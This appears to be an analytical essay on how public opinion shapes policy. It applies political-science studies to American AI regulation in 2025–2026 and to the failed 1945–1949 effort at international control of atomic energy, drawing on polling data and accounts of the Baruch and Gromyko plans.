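Page and Shapiro (1983), in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, compared changes in American opinion from 1935 to 1979 with later changes in policy, across a much wider range of subjects than arms control. When both changed, policy moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time, compared with the half expected by chance. They matched most often when the change in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was salient. Page and Shapiro concluded that opinion affects policy more than policy affects opinion, but warned against assuming that American government is responsive in general.

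Polling evidence may overstate the public's influence on policy, because pollsters mostly ask about subjects already in the news. Governments may pay less attention to the public on the many technical questions that no pollster asks about. Opinion and policy can also both respond to the same event, such as a war, in which case policy would have changed even if officials had ignored the polls.

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found much less evidence of public influence in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They checked whether policy changes proposed in 1,779 survey questions between 1981 and 2002 happened within four years of each question. For each proposal, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and people at the 90th percentile of income, and recorded which major interest groups were for or against it. Middle-income support predicted policy when considered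 by itself, but its effect almost disappeared once the model also included the views of affluent people and interest groups, whose effects remained substantial.

Both studies could be right. The earlier one did not separate people by income. If the opinions of rich and middle-income people usually change together, policy will seem to follow the public even if officials listen only to the rich.

That similarity is also the main difficulty with the later study. When two groups nearly always agree, a statistical model can estimate their separate influence only from the few cases in which they differ. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Wlezien found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got the outcome they wanted 53% of the time and the middle group 47%. Another critic, Omar Bashir,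 argued that the later study's model would tend to underestimate the influence of ordinary citizens even if they had a lot of it.

Gilens replied to his critics that people have no real influence if they get their way only because the rich happen to agree with them. He also stressed cases where income groups disagreed by a wide margin. A count of majorities treats these the same as narrow disagreements. The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary citizens have almost no influence, but it does less to weaken the finding about interest groups, since the critics mostly compared income groups.

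Without separating rich from poor, the study also found that changes favoured by a narrow majority of the public happened about 30% of the time, and changes with 80% support about 43% of the time. Most proposals with "virtually unanimous" backing still failed, because American government makes it easier to block a change than to pass one.

### AI rules in 2025 and 2026

Most Americans wanted mandatory rules for AI in 2025 and 2026, including voters in competitive districts and states. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) reports surveys of likely voters in ten toss-up House districts in January and in eight states with competitive Senate races in February. In both, 81% preferred regulatory guardrails, while 8% in the House poll and 6% in the Senate poll preferred no regulation. The wording made guardrails an easy choice, and the House poll averaged fewer than 300 people per district,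 too few to tell us much about any single race. But polls with fairer alternatives still found majorities of over 60%, enough to influence policy on Graham's scale.

Congress did not pass a general AI safety law, but it preserved the states' freedom to regulate AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. That September, California required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York enacted a similar law in December, to take effect in January 2027. Also in December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The federal government responded to demands for safety rules with the voluntary accord of September 2026.

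Low salience partly explains why Congress didn't act. Very few voters ranked AI among their top issues, so a member of Congress could ignore the majority at little political risk, as we would expect from Page and Shapiro's results. But the issue was not obviously more important to voters in state elections, so low salience does not explain why California and New York acted when Congress didn't.

The industry's lobbying fits Gilens and Page's conclusions. Technology investors and executives committed more than $100 million to Leading the Future, a political fund opposing strict state rules. Industry opposition seems to have affected the content of state laws more than whether states passed any. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 before signing the 2025 law, and New York's governor narrowed her state's bill before signing it. The industry was also divided. Anthropic gave $20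 million to a group that supports regulation, and by September 2026 several leading executives wanted development to slow down.

Party control best explains the difference between Washington and these two states. Democrats governed California and New York, while Republicans held Congress and President Trump, also a Republican, opposed binding rules. Trump could refuse to sign a bill without persuading the public. In the AP-NORC poll that the Los Angeles Times reported, 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI, and Page and colleagues found that unpopular presidents do not shift opinion. But party control explains only part of the federal inaction. Congress also passed no general AI safety law in 2023 or 2024, when Democrats held the Senate and the presidency, and Texas, which Republicans govern, enacted a narrower AI law in 2025.

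Congress found it easier to act on a specific harm than to require safety tests. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. Nearly every member of Congress had voted for it, and major technology companies supported it. Safety tests would impose costs on some of those companies to prevent disasters that have not yet happened.

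Opposition to local data centres had more effect than support for AI safety standards, although the majority was smaller. Towns and states restricted construction, as did voters at the ballot box. The projects affected people's daily lives, and a town council or local referendum could decide on them without the Senate or the president. These differences suggest that salience and who has the power to decide can matter more than the size of the majority.

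Under the thermostatic model, people respond to the policy they think they have, so they may demand less regulation if they believe the accord has made AI companies safer, even if the companies change little. Polls in October showed no sign of this, but the accord was only weeks old. Comparing demand for federal rules in California and in states without an AI safety law might show whether binding rules reduce that demand, though the states differ in many other ways.

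The November elections came too late to affect what the government did in 2025 and most of 2026, except where politicians acted with them in mind. Voters who wanted stricter rules also had no obvious party to vote for. Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans in the AP-NORC poll thought their own party was better at handling AI. The Democrats' victories may matter more from January 2027, when the new Congress meets. But Trump's term runs until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. A binding federal law would therefore need either his signature or the votes of many Republicans.

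## Public and elite opinion on international control of atomic energy, 1945–1949

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and in 1946 its government offered to give them up if other countries accepted international control. This offer is the closest precedent for an international programme to contain a dangerous technology. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines it for lessons about AI, but also notes large differences between the two cases, including that the world had already seen atomic bombs destroy two cities.

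### How international control became American policy

In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and President Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and negotiate over control. Neither agreed. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, later raised the subject with Roosevelt and his successor, Harry Truman, also without success. Truman acted only after Hiroshima, telling Congress in October 1945 that he would discuss control with Britain and Canada. In December Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy.

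Graham thinks public opinion forced a reluctant government to negotiate international control. Most of the cabinet and the military leadership opposed it, while 70 to 79% of Americans wanted negotiations. But the earliest poll he cites for that level of support dates from December, two months after Truman's message to Congress. There is better evidence that public opinion influenced James Byrnes, the secretary of state, who had a confidential national poll completed within 24 hours that month. Graham believes the poll strengthened Byrnes's growing support for control. Zaidi and Dafoe say Byrnes came to support it because the bomb had not made the Soviet Union easier to bargain with. The British government was also pressing for talks, as Truman acknowledged in his memoirs. Public opinion probably made negotiations hard to refuse, but Truman had other reasons to begin them.

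### What Acheson and Lilienthal proposed

In January 1946 Byrnes set up a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, drafted most of its report, which the committee finished in March. The committee thought that inspection alone would not prevent cheating, so it proposed that an international body should do the dangerous work itself:

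1. The United Nations would create an Atomic Development Authority to own and run all mining and refining of the raw materials for atomic energy.
2. Only the authority would carry out "dangerous" activities, meaning those with military uses. Governments would shut down their own.
3. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would have a decisive advantage if the system collapsed.
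4. Countries could still build nuclear power stations under licence and inspection. The authority would supply them with "denatured" fuel, which was supposed to be useless for bombs.
5. The United States would transfer its materials and plants in phases, and would continue its own atomic work until the authority existed.

The fourth step relied on Oppenheimer's idea of adding another isotope, a variant of the same element, to reactor fuel so that the fuel could not explode. Other scientists soon pointed out, correctly, that this was impractical. The report was also vague about what would happen to existing American bombs, probably on purpose, because some supporters wanted to destroy them and others wanted the United Nations to keep them.

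### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives found him acceptable. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal report. He threatened to resign three times before the talks opened, and each time he won assurances that weakened the report. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered Baruch's plan with one of his own.

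| Issue | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and refineries | The authority owns them | Private industry runs them under licence or inspection | No international ownership |
| First step | Set up the authority, then transfer plants in phases | Survey Soviet raw materials | Ban atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Phased transfer, final use unclear | Kept until safeguards work | Destroyed within three months |
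| Security Council veto on atomic matters | Stays | Abolished | Stays |
| Punishment for violations | Left open | Swift and certain, possibly by atomic attack | Left to each country's own laws |

Some of Baruch's changes were popular. Americans strongly favoured inspection and liked the idea of abolishing the veto. A narrow majority also supported international ownership, but Baruch sided with uranium mine owners who lobbied against it. This fits Graham's view that a narrow majority rarely defeats organised opponents.

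Baruch argued mostly about the veto, but critics such as Acheson and the journalist Walter Lippmann thought it hardly mattered, because if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war whatever the Security Council decided. The order of the steps towards international control mattered more. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviet Union could bargain only with information the Americans lacked, namely how far its atomic research had got and how much uranium it had. Baruch wanted it to reveal both at the start, while the United States kept its bombs and could still back out.

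### How the talks ended

Baruch presented his plan in June 1946, and Gromyko replied within days. Historians believe that the Soviet government did not expect the United States to accept Gromyko's plan. By the middle of the year Truman's government had lost hope as well, and it continued the talks mainly for propaganda.

When Fred Eberstadt, a member of Baruch's delegation, privately suggested to Gromyko that they end the talks, Baruch rebuked him: "We must go on until the people generally come to the opinion we have." That autumn, polls showed growing support for making atomic bombs and falling trust in the Soviet Union, and Baruch got permission to conclude his negotiations. On 30 December ten members of the commission voted for his plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. No plan could work without the Soviet Union, so its abstention amounted to a veto. Formal talks continued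 until 1950 but achieved nothing.

### What Americans knew in 1946

The American Social Science Research Council sponsored national surveys in June and August 1946, before and after the navy tested atomic bombs at Bikini. Eberhart (1947) reports mainly on the intensive interviews, in which people explained their answers. Ninety-eight per cent of respondents had heard of the bomb, but a third could not give even a general purpose for the United Nations, such as working for peace. Among those who said they had voted in 1944, one in five could not.

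Interviewers asked only the two-thirds of respondents who knew of the United Nations whether it should control the bomb. Those people were overwhelmingly opposed, but most of them understood the proposal as giving the bomb secret to foreign countries. If 80% of those asked were opposed, for example, they would make up only about 53% of all adults. The surveys are therefore poor evidence that most Americans had considered international control and rejected it.

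Most of the opponents had just told the interviewer that other countries could develop the bomb fairly soon. If so, secrecy could protect the United States only briefly, but many did not draw that conclusion. Some trusted American science to stay ahead, and well over a third of all respondents expected the country to develop a defence before anyone else had the bomb. Others thought the American monopoly kept the whole world safe because the United States had no wish to attack anyone, and few considered how other countries might see it.

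Half of the respondents were not at all worried about the bomb, and only a quarter admitted to being worried. Only one in seven of the unworried said that there was no real threat. Most said that they could do nothing about it, were too busy with their own lives, or left such things to the government and scientists. This low level of public concern gave negotiators a good deal of freedom.

### Control, the secret and production

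Americans supported international control in some polls and opposed it in others, depending on what the pollster said it involved. Graham collected 131 questions on the subject from 39 surveys, and Zaidi and Dafoe report several more. Where the table gives no percentage, the majority or lead was narrow.

| What the pollster asked about | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An agreement among the powers never to use atomic bombs in war | October 1945 | 67% in favour |
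| International control through the UN Security Council | October 1945 | 17% in favour |
| Sharing the secret with other countries | September 1945 | About 70% against |
| Negotiating international control | December 1945, March 1946 | 70–79% in favour |
| Handing American bombs to an international organisation without waiting for others | June 1946 | 52% against |
| Stopping production and destroying American bombs without waiting for others | November 1946 | 68% against |
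| Stopping production for a year to help the negotiations | November 1946 | More in favour than against |
| Stopping production as part of international control | February and October 1947 | Majority in favour |
| Putting American atomic factories under an international agency | 1947–49 | Majority in favour |

Support for international control fell most when poll questions mentioned the secret of the atomic bomb. When a question combined sharing the secret with a popular idea such as inspection, most people rejected the combined proposal. Support for international cooperation on AI fell in a similar way in 2026, when respondents were told that the United States would have to cede control.

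Scientists tried to explain that there was no single secret to the atomic bomb. The basic science was already public, and building a bomb mainly took industry, money and skilled engineers. But opponents of international control kept using the word "secret". In September 1945 someone told the press, wrongly, that cabinet members who supported control wanted to give the bomb away, and those supporters were on the defensive from then on.

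Among Americans, opposition to making more atomic bombs fell from 48% in the autumn of 1945 to about a quarter by November 1946. The questions were not identical, so the true change may have been smaller. Most Americans had come to support making bombs when there was no international agreement to stop, but in 1947 a narrow majority would still have stopped production under such an agreement.

### As trust in the Soviet Union fell

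Pollsters repeatedly asked whether the Soviet Union would cooperate with the United States after the war. On average, 48% of respondents thought it would between July 1942 and September 1945, 37% between then and the end of 1946, and 22% from early 1947 until news of the first Soviet atomic test in September 1949.

Expectations of an agreement also fell. Early in 1947 a third of Americans thought international control had a chance of success, but by October fewer than 15% called the chances good. Support for negotiating fell much less, and support for international ownership of atomic factories did not fall. People who lost trust in the Soviet Union seem to have still wanted an agreement even though they no longer expected one.

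Distrust of the Soviet Union cannot be the main reason the public wanted to keep the atomic secret. About 70% of the public already opposed sharing it in September 1945, when trust in the Soviets was still close to its highest level. They objected to sharing it with any country or with the United Nations.

### Scientists, Congress, the military and the negotiators

Scientists from the Manhattan Project formed groups to campaign for international control. They gave interviews and speeches, and about thirty of them went to Washington in the last three months of 1945. They warned that the Soviet Union would have the bomb within a few years, while General Leslie Groves, who had run the project, usually said it would take twenty. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, so the scientists were right, and so were the many Americans who had told pollsters that other countries would need less than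 five years. But in October 1947 about 60% of the public wrongly thought the Soviet Union was already making bombs in quantity.

Graham thinks the scientists lost credibility because many of them had opposed bombing Japanese cities, which 85% of Americans approved of in August 1945. He cites no poll showing that people distrusted the scientists, and Zaidi and Dafoe describe enormous public respect for them. The scientists' greater problem was probably lack of time. Until August 1946 Congress was deciding whether civilians or the military should control atomic energy at home, and scientists put more effort into that fight than into studying plans for international control. They were unhappy about Baruch's appointment but had no effective response.

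The scientists had little influence on the officials who made policy. George Kennan, a leading State Department expert on the Soviet Union, said the scientists were as politically innocent as six-year-old girls. Truman dismissed Oppenheimer as a "cry-baby scientist" after Oppenheimer spoke of having blood on his hands.

Leading senators insisted on strict inspection before the United States gave anything up. Byrnes increased their opposition by leaving powerful sceptics in Congress out of his diplomacy in late 1945. Democratic politicians supported international control more than Republican politicians did, but Graham found almost no difference between the parties among the general public.

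Military leaders wanted to keep the bomb. Groves told Congress in January 1946 that the United States needed either an enforceable world agreement or exclusive supremacy for itself and its allies. Few people could check his claims, because he controlled most of the information. That month, military planners assumed they would have 196 bombs, but the country had about seven at the end of the year. Truman was shocked in 1947 to learn how few there were. News of Soviet atomic spies in February 1946 strengthened the case for secrecy and weakened support for international control among politicians and the public.

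Several of those responsible for the negotiations did not believe in them. Oppenheimer told Lilienthal that Baruch's team had no hope of agreement and was talking of preparing Americans for a Soviet refusal. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, some officials who put national power first still backed the talks, because international control was popular and they could blame the Soviet Union if the talks failed. By mid-1947 even Oppenheimer wanted the United States to withdraw.

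### Why international control failed

Public opinion limited what the American government could offer, because senators would have struggled to defend a treaty that seemed to give away the atomic secret. But voters did not require all of Baruch's terms. A narrow majority accepted the international ownership that he had cut back, and more people favoured than opposed a one-year halt in production, which the government never offered.

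Graham blames supporters of control for not studying the polls as closely as Baruch did. Wallace, for example, called for an end to bomb production when he could have proposed a temporary halt, which was more popular. Supporters also failed to reach most of the public. In February 1947 only 45% of Americans had heard of the Baruch Plan. Support for control was 55% among the public as a whole and nearly ten points higher among those who had heard of the plan. Graham infers that wider awareness would have raised support, but people who had heard of the plan may already have been keener on international cooperation. Even if publicity had made everyone as favourable as this group, support would have been no more than about 65%.

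Officials' distrust of the Soviet Union explains the American position better than public opinion does. Many officials expected the American atomic monopoly to last for years and thought it gave them an advantage over the Soviets, so they saw little reason to make concessions. Most of the public wanted negotiations, and officials could satisfy that wish without making an offer the Soviets might accept.

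Soviet interests were probably the hardest obstacle. After August 1945 Stalin was determined to build his own bomb, and he opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Forty years later Gromyko was still certain that Stalin would not have given up the bomb. Inspection was a problem for any Soviet leader, because inspections thorough enough to reassure Americans would also have shown them Soviet weaknesses. Strict inspection and no veto, the measures American voters liked most, were therefore among those Stalin was least likely to accept.

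Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the attempt at international control failed for so many reasons that removing one of them would probably not have produced an agreement. They think an agreement would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or two powers of roughly equal strength. Historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones, and a single case cannot show how much each cause contributed. But the Soviet bomb programme continued throughout the talks, which supports the view that a more generous American offer would not have been enough.

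Stronger and better organised public support might have changed the American offer. It could have made a temporary halt in production politically safer, or put pressure on Baruch to let the United States and the Soviet Union reveal their resources at the same time. It might also have delayed the December 1946 vote. These changes would have tested more fairly what the Soviet Union would accept, but they could not have forced Stalin to admit inspectors or made Oppenheimer's denatured fuel safe.

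Support for international control rose again after the Soviet test. Between 60 and 69% of Americans wanted negotiations, and slightly more favoured sharing the secret than opposed it. In February 1950, 49% wanted to try for an agreement on the atomic bomb before the United States tried to make a hydrogen bomb. After Truman announced that the country would develop one, 69% wanted to try for an agreement covering both weapons. Graham treats this as a 20-point change of opinion, but only the first question involved delaying the hydrogen bomb, so part of the rise probably comes from the difference in wording. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union followed within a few years.
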